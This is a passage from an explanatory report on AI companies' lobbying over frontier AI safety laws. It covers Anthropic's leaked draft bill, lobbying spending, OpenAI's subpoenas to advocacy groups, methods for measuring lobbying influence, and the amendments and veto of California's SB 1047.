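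Anthropic at first defended the text, and a spokesperson told Politico that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his reply, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino wrote that the draft translated the company's June policy framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

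Cimino defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse and compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary workplace dangers don't include the permanent loss of human control, and that even under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward. Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with Politico's report that the draft explicitly barred every other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model.

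The argument resumed in December, when Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered in his long post, where he took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and writing the override of state laws too broadly. He wrote that he had not read the text because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement, which called the text "this bill" and urged Congress to act on its policies.

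He also listed what Anthropic would support from then on: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and a power to block unsafe models. Federal law would serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. These positions are much closer to what the critics wanted, and Anthropic's response to the bills now before Congress will show whether it acts on them. The company already has influence there. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold.

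Amodei still defended the role of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may grow careless and approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be rigorous. He admitted that this looks like self-protection and asked critics to consider the argument anyway. It deserves consideration because a rule that benefits a company can also be sound, and the government's conduct that summer supports his worry about arbitrary power.

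The history of chemical regulation, which Cimino offered as a model, suggests the opposite. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same power until 2019, after Congress rewrote the law.

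## How do companies press lawmakers and the public?

Most people learned of Anthropic's draft bill from a leak, and much of the industry's other work on legislation is also hard to see. Companies hire lobbyists, act through trade groups, suggest amendments, offer expertise, employ former officials, fund researchers and buy advertisements. OpenAI has also sent subpoenas to its critics.

Most of these methods are legal and ordinary. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and lawmakers need to know how a bill would affect the companies it covers. Critics object when a company conceals its role, pays people who appear independent, or intimidates opponents. Some also object to how much companies spend, even when they do so openly.

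### What policy experts have seen

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

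| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying what they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of engineers and executives |
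| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring content and events, cultivating journalists |

Companies can influence legislation before anyone drafts a bill by setting the agenda. If they persuade lawmakers that the main question is how to beat China, lawmakers will be less receptive to a proposal for licensing. Some experts also worried that lawmakers might base laws on what companies already do under voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023. SB 53 partly bears this out, since it requires developers to publish such policies.

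Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that Andreessen and Sacks emphasize. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, which left out the people who knew most about the companies' plans. They also looked only for harmful influence, so the study can't show how often industry advice improves a law.

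In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see the companies' control of the public narrative as a threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is "red tape." These arguments may be common because companies coordinate them or because many people believe them.

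### Lobbying expenditure

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

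The second-quarter amounts below come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. The subjects come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Subjects in its filings for early 2026 include |
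|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million | Child safety, copyright, chips |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | Education, tax, trade, copyright |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defense contracts |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

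Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly lobbying spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TipRanks. The firm has outspent the trade group for the American venture capital industry, and its lobbyists also work on cryptocurrency and defense, according to TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*.

Lobbying totals differ between sources. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million, possibly because the two groups treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, a third less than Issue One gives for Alphabet. Trends within one source are therefore more reliable than comparisons between sources.

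The totals don't show how much a company spent on safety bills, because the law doesn't require a breakdown by subject. If Meta spent a tenth of its second-quarter budget on frontier AI safety and Anthropic spent half, Anthropic would have spent almost $1 million on the subject and Meta about $600,000, even though Meta's total was three times as large. The totals also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic favored binding rules in 2026, and it also had an urgent reason to lobby on the export controls that took its models offline in June.

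Federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where the American frontier AI laws have passed. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said in June 2025 that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling members of the legislature, which is a common form of lobbying.

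Some paid advice never appears in lobbying reports. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the head of TurbineOne, a defense AI company, says he worked with a Washington lobbying firm on messaging strategy. The article explains that nobody has to disclose the fees because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. It also reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of what AI companies spent, because it includes fees from opponents such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which fights them over copyright, and leaves out the companies' in-house lobbyists.

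### Trade groups

According to The Nation (2024), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet while it fought SB 1047, but OpenAI itself took no public position on the bill until August 2024. Transformer found that all seven of the largest AI companies it examined either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a group that did.

Trade groups also opposed New York's RAISE Act. Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and several other trade groups and free-market think tanks signed a joint letter against it, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The Chamber of Progress's members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).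 At least two groups that represent Google therefore opposed the bill, though Google may not have agreed with everything they said.

Overlapping membership makes lists of opponents hard to interpret. Opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Such a tally can count a company, its investors and its trade groups separately, and can give a trade group with hundreds of members the same weight as one start-up. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest source of influence, because governments often defer to it.

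It is ordinary for a company to join a trade group, but critics object when the company publicly welcomes regulation while the group tries to defeat every specific bill. A company can answer this criticism by saying where it disagrees with the group, as Anthropic in effect did when it wrote to Governor Newsom in favor of the amended SB 1047.

### Amendments and model bills

Companies can also try to change a bill instead of defeating it. While California was negotiating SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s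 AI safety law*).

There is a reasonable case for letting one set of paperwork satisfy several governments, but Californians could have lost information that SB 53 was meant to give them. The bill requires developers to publish, while the EU code mainly requires them to report to officials. A federal agreement might also have imposed much weaker duties than the state law. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin said this description was deeply at odds with his experience.

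In Illinois, companies backed rival bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which required a public safety plan, and Anthropic supported SB 3261, which covered harm to children as well as catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was very weak on liability and unlikely to pass. When companies back a bill openly, others can at least compare the texts, which they couldn't do with the draft Anthropic circulated in Congress.

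Companies can propose amendments at stages that attract little attention. In 2024 a California bill would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. Before it left the Senate Appropriations Committee, legislators lowered the fines and made the companies' liability harder to prove. Pluribus News found that the amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, said they "completely changed" its purpose and that opponents had deliberately targeted the appropriations process. He shelved the bill. It did not concern catastrophic risk, but the same legislature considered SB 1047 that summer.

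### Expertise and former officials

Legislators usually know less about AI than the companies do. Developers can tell them whether a test is feasible or whether a definition would cover the wrong systems, and Wei and colleagues accept that such help is often desirable. But Dickinson notes that the main sources of this expertise have an interest in the outcome. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer compared it to disputing a military strategy with generals who can always produce better statistics.

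Companies also choose what information to withhold. One expert pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models, although other developers still released such information at the time. A lawmaker who asks whether a model is dangerous may have to rely on the facts its developer chooses to disclose.

Some companies help pay for technical staff in government. The former staffer said such staff sometimes make congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. The staff might be catching unworkable ideas or favoring the industry, and the interviews can't show which. Executives can also advise the government directly. Zuckerberg, Andreessen, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison sit on a White House AI advisory council, according to Issue One.

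Companies that hire former officials gain knowledge of government and access to the officials' former colleagues. Cédric O, once a senior French official and a critic of the technology industry, joined the founders of Mistral and then lobbied for looser treatment of its models in the EU's AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, which looks bad but doesn't show that the aide secured the second seat.

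When people move between government and AI companies, officials may go easy on a likely future employer or sell access that other citizens don't have. But people need to be able to leave government for other work, and agencies need staff who understand the technology. The experts disagreed about how serious these risks were in early 2024, since there were few AI rules to enforce. Several expected the risks to grow once there were more. Companies that support regulation also hire former officials, and Anthropic has employed some from the Biden administration.

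### Research and advertising

Academic research on large models needs computing power that few universities can afford. A company that supplies it can influence which questions researchers study without telling anyone what to conclude. One expert recalled a conversation at an AI fairness conference among strong critics of corporate influence, a large share of whom turned out to have had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Companies can also promote people who already agree with them, for example by inviting them onto advisory boards. These people's opinions are sincere, but the companies' support makes the opinions seem more widespread than they are.

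Academic names can appear in industry lobbying campaigns. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM started, wrote to New York's legislative leaders on June 10, 2025, to oppose the RAISE Act. In the letter, the group described itself as representing the open-source community, including "academic experts" (AI Alliance, 2025). Its members included New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. But a university's membership is little evidence of what its researchers think of a particular bill.

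That November, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the alliance ran advertisements saying that the bill would "stifle job growth." The advertisements warned of a slowdown in an industry that supports 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York. That figure covers the state's whole technology sector, whereas the bill covered only a few very large developers. Readers could easily have mistaken the figure for an estimate of the jobs at risk.

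Advertising can cost far more than registered lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a $25 million TechNet campaign about beneficial uses of AI. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate $25 million would cover 14 years of lobbying. Advertising is ordinary persuasion as long as people can see who paid for it, and the usual complaints are about misleading claims and hidden sponsors.

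### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which supported the bill, also received one. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which parties to a lawsuit can send to outsiders. OpenAI sent these as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk over whether the company had abandoned its original nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

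OpenAI asked for any documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for any communications with him or Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Calvin said no such documents existed, according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz. Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Encode refused to hand over documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more from the company.

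Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI in practice wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Insurers later refused to cover the group's legal risks, and at least one said the Musk dispute was the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

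OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account after Calvin published his story on October 10. He wrote that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information and that Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions." OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial rivals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence, not to start a new lawsuit.

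Some people close to OpenAI were unconvinced. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, criticized what she called "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work.

Kwon's explanation accounts for only some of OpenAI's demands. If Musk had secretly paid for a group that backed him in court, OpenAI would have had good reason to find out. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or Johnston's contacts with journalists for the lawsuit. OpenAI's intent is difficult to prove, but people may hesitate to speak to a small group if they expect a large company to obtain their messages. The pressure didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed. Calvin kept quiet until then so that the debate would stay on the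 bill's merits.

Of all these methods, sending opponents broad subpoenas is the hardest to defend as ordinary participation in politics. Opponents can still argue back when a company lobbies a lawmaker, but a broad subpoena forces them to spend time and pay legal fees even if they have done nothing wrong.

### Who pays for safety advocacy?

Kwon's complaint about undisclosed funding would apply to many American nonprofits, which generally don't have to name their donors publicly. But critics have long said that a few wealthy people pay for the campaign against catastrophic risk. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that professional AI-risk researchers were "paid to be doomers."

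The known donors are few and very rich. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, which also backed the bill, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

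Safety advocates also use some of the methods they criticize, such as writing model legislation and funding academic research. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow paid by a foundation worried about extinction might favor that foundation's priorities, just as one paid with Google's money might favor Google.

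A few of the donors have had financial interests too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, were early investors in Anthropic and could profit from laws that favored it. These investments are a reason to examine their proposals closely, but they don't explain support for bills that would also restrict Anthropic.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic's lobbying is part of the total POGO reported. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) also includes Anthropic among the donors who gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. The Center objects to the scale of the spending, which it says drowns out the public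 whatever policy the donors prefer.

Industry does far more direct lobbying on AI than other groups do. It hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists. By comparison, the advocacy group Encode had three full-time employees when OpenAI subpoenaed it.

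Lobbying figures understate the safety movement's resources as well as the industry's. US law limits how much lobbying charities can do, so their donors' money goes largely to research, training and public education, which the federal lobbying totals don't include. The groups also depend on a few donors, and many would lose much of their income if one or two foundations changed their priorities, while Meta can pay its lobbyists out of its sales.

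## How can anyone tell whether lobbying changed a law?

Lobbying totals show how hard companies tried to influence a law. To learn whether they succeeded, researchers would have to compare the law with the one legislators would have passed without any lobbying, and they can only estimate what that law would have contained.

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure partly because companies lobby hardest against bills they think are likely to pass. Suppose lobbying halves a bill's chance of passing. Companies ignore ten bills that each have a 20 percent chance and fight ten that would each have an 80 percent chance without lobbying. About two of the bills they ignore pass, and so do about four of the bills they fight. An observer might conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it pass, although the companies stopped about four bills that would otherwise have passed.

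Most proposals also fail even without much opposition. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. Federal policy had not changed on 58 of them four years later. A lobbyist hired to stop change will therefore look successful more often than not.

Officials may also already agree with the lobbyist. About 40 percent of the advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, who often worked closely with outside groups. In *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues point out that groups often donate to members of Congress who are known to share their views. If a legislator takes a company's money and votes its way, the company may have donated because the legislator already agreed with it.

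### Tracing requests and changes

The most direct test is to follow a bill through its changes. A researcher collects every dated version, along with the letters, testimony and leaked drafts in which people asked for changes. For each change, the researcher checks who requested it, whether the request came before the change, and how closely the wording matches. Finally, the researcher looks for other explanations, such as the same request from a university or a warning from the legislature's own lawyers.

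A match between an amendment and a company's request is strong evidence of influence if the wording is unusual and no one else asked for it, but weak evidence if fifty groups asked legislators to "narrow the bill." Participants' accounts can help, but lobbyists have reason to claim credit and officials have reason to deny being swayed. A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence. For example, the legislator who authored California's 2024 social media bill complained that amendments resembling Meta's recommendations had changed its purpose.

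Tracing works well for bills such as SB 1047, whose successive versions are public, but badly for private conversations. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) describes off-the-record talks between lobbyists and regulators, which are common before an agency publishes a draft rule and appear to keep some proposals off the agenda. If a legislator drops an idea after a phone call, there may be no earlier version to compare. Even when a change exactly matches a lobbyist's request, the legislator might have made it anyway.

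### Preference attainment

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what the final law contains. Researchers place the group's position, the original proposal and the outcome on a scale, then measure how far the outcome moved toward the group:

gain = distance from proposal to group's position − distance from final law to group's position

Suppose 0 means no law and 100 means the strictest law anyone wants. A bill starts at 80, a company asks for 20, and the final law is at 50. The company began 60 points from its goal and ended 30 points away, so it got half of the change it asked for.

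Measured success depends on the starting point. With no law, the company would have been 20 points from its stated goal, so by that standard the law left it 10 points worse off. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers consider what happens if no law passes. Companies can also ask for more than they expect to get. If this one had asked for no law, the same law would have given it 30 of the 80 points it wanted, or 38 percent.

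This method lets researchers compare many groups across many provisions, which makes it useful for a long law such as the EU's AI Act. But it measures success, which can come from luck. If the officials in charge had wanted the final outcome all along, the company would have got the same score for doing nothing. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this problem with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, including leaders of groups that lobby little or not at all.

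### Comparing similar bills

Another approach is to compare the bill with similar ones that met less opposition. Ideally, they would have gone through the same legislature in the same year, imposed similar costs and duties, and reached the same governor. If the heavily opposed bills failed much more often, lobbying would be a plausible reason.

Comparing the fates of different bills is difficult because opposition depends on what a bill does. Most companies had less to fear from the other AI bills that Newsom signed around the time he vetoed SB 1047. He later signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same author. A governor who never spoke to a lobbyist might have made the same choices. Comparisons are more convincing when they cover many bills, especially if researchers can separate a bill's strictness from the strength of the opposition, but they still can't show which conversation or letter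 made the difference.

### What one veto can show

A veto that follows heavy lobbying, such as the veto of SB 1047, is weaker evidence of influence if the governor often vetoes bills anyway. *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received in 2024. That is a veto rate of 15.7 percent, close to the ten-year average of 15 percent.

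Suppose an observer considers two theories equally likely. In the first, lobbying has no effect on the governor, and a heavily lobbied bill faces the usual 15.7 percent chance of a veto. In the second, lobbying raises that chance to 50 percent. If there were 1,000 heavily lobbied bills under each theory, the governor would veto 157 under the first and 500 under the second. Since 500 of those 657 vetoes occur under the second theory, a single veto should raise the observer's confidence in that theory from 50 to 76 percent.

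But even if lobbying works, the governor would have vetoed 157 of those 500 bills without it. Lobbying caused only the other 343, which is 52 percent of all 657 vetoes. So the observer should be fairly confident that lobbying can sway the governor, but should give only about even odds that it caused this veto.

The usual veto rate may be a poor estimate of a particular bill's chance of being vetoed. The state's budget problems accounted for 41 percent of Newsom's vetoes in 2023, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. If the same was true in 2024, he vetoed only about 9.3 percent of bills for other reasons. But a bill that creates new legal duties and divides the governor's own party might face a 30 percent chance of a veto even without lobbying.

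| Chance of a veto without lobbying | Confidence that lobbying works, after one veto | Chance that lobbying caused this veto |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3% (budget vetoes left out) | 84% | 69% |
| 15.7% (all bills in 2024) | 76% | 52% |
| 30% (an assumed rate for a contentious bill) | 63% | 25% |

All three rows use the assumption that effective lobbying raises the chance of a veto to 50 percent. One veto is moderate evidence at best that lobbying worked, and it is weak evidence if the bill was already likely to be vetoed. The background veto rate also varies. Newsom vetoed fewer than 8 percent of bills in 2021 (CalMatters, 2024), and earlier California governors' rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent (Micheli, *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*, 2024).

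A pattern across several bills would be more informative. If ten heavily lobbied bills each had a 15.7 percent chance of being vetoed, the governor would veto five or more of them only about once in 80 times. Even if he did, someone would still have to rule out that companies had chosen to fight bills he already disliked.

### Does money win?

Baumgartner and colleagues tried to avoid the usual bias toward famous lobbying victories. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active organizations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on. Some issues were major, such as trade with China, and others were obscure. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side" and compared the resources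 of the 214 sides.

An advocate's resources barely predicted its success, with correlations ranging from −0.04 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues where the researchers could compare them, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent.

Leech and colleagues describe a lobbying campaign that failed despite having money, support from consumer groups and no organized opponents. In 1999, telephone companies and nearly 100 allied groups set out to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with only two votes against it, but the Senate had other priorities, and the next year the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone.

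Lobbying could still matter despite these results. When one side mobilizes, the other often does too, and their efforts can cancel out, though either side might lose if it stopped. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won years earlier. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the findings with a study of over 2,000 policy questions by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both results could be right, since officials may often agree with business even when extra spending doesn't win them over.

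Baumgartner and colleagues found a larger effect of resources when they compared each side directly with its opponents and accounted for other factors. For a side defending existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources raised the estimated chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 percent. For a side seeking change, the same move raised it from 17 to 32 percent. The president's position mattered even more. Defenders had an estimated 88 percent chance of success when the administration wasn't pushing for change and a 29 percent chance when it was.

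Only 19 of the study's 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The better-funded side kept existing policy in six of the seven cases where it was defending it. When it wanted change, it got some in five of twelve cases, about the same rate as across all 98 issues. There are few cases and the data are more than 20 years old, but they may be a better guide to AI lobbying than the overall averages, since industry's lobbyists on AI greatly outnumber everyone else's. Companies that oppose a new safety law are defending existing policy, where money seems to help most, but when they ask Congress to override state laws, they are seeking change.

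### Comments on agency rules

Regulators leave a fuller written record than legislators do. A US federal agency that wants to issue a rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it publishes the final version. Researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. It also found that businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, businesses sent more than 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent.

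Comparing requests with actual changes gives better evidence of influence than a spending total. But businesses may also send more useful technical information, and an agency should correct mistakes that their comments reveal. Yackee's 2019 review cautions that causes are hard to establish because such studies observe patterns without an experiment. It also distinguishes influence over some rules from capture of an agency.

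Later findings are mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they rejected, particularly those from well-funded groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Counting mentions would therefore overestimate commenters' influence.

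In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined who brings evidence to regulators on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. Removing very short submissions, duplicates and unusable files left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against hand-labeled documents. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type.

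In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade groups cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to their trade groups.

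More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work. Of the 779, 38 accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments give little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least through this channel alone. That is reasonable, but counting citations is a crude way to measure an information advantage, because a developer's most valuable knowledge may be unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything. The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources. But an advocacy group can cite many kinds of sources that all support its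 side, and the researchers did not record which policies the groups favored.

The study can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals and requests had not led to regulation. It offers even less evidence about legislation, since legislators have no general duty to publish the requests they receive or explain why they rejected them, and companies can make their case in private meetings. The findings would be more relevant if Congress passed a law like the draft SAFE AI Act, because companies could then try to influence the government's safety standards through public comments as well as in private.

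## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

SB 1047 is unusually well documented. The legislature published each version of the bill with its staff's analyses, and several letters in which companies asked for changes are public. These documents show fairly clearly who changed the bill, but they are weaker evidence of why Governor Newsom vetoed it.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with major amendments on August 15. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

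Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the amendments had made the bill milder. The campaign against the bill may be the reason, but most of the increase could also have come from senators who had not voted in May, since there were seven of them among the 40 senators and only one senator did not vote in August. To override the veto, supporters needed two-thirds of each house. They had enough votes in the Senate but were six short of the 54 they needed in the Assembly, and no California legislature had overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

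### The August amendments

An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes as a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

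The state could also have sought penalties before any harm occurred. Under the June version, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, not counting labor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A developer that had spent $100 million could therefore have owed $10 million for a defective safety plan.

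In a letter to the Appropriations Committee's chair on July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted the state to require a published safety plan without dictating what the plan contained. Under its proposal, a developer whose weak plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train a model to refuse. It agreed that courts shouldn't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, since the maker can't prevent that.

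The table compares the main August amendments with earlier requests.

| Amendment | Who had asked for it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a board of nine |
| No penalty of perjury | Anthropic; Y Combinator had attacked the clause | Developers still had to file signed statements of compliance |
| "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic criticized the old standard and proposed a test based on the new one | The duty to prevent unreasonable risks |
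| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | The attorney general could still ask a court for an order earlier |
| No uniform pricing rule for models and computing | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies | Nothing |
| $10 million minimum before a modifier became a developer | Anthropic, which wanted a higher minimum for costly models | The original developer's responsibility for smaller modifications |
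| Public computing center moved to the University of California | The Assembly privacy committee | A plan for the center, with no guaranteed funding |

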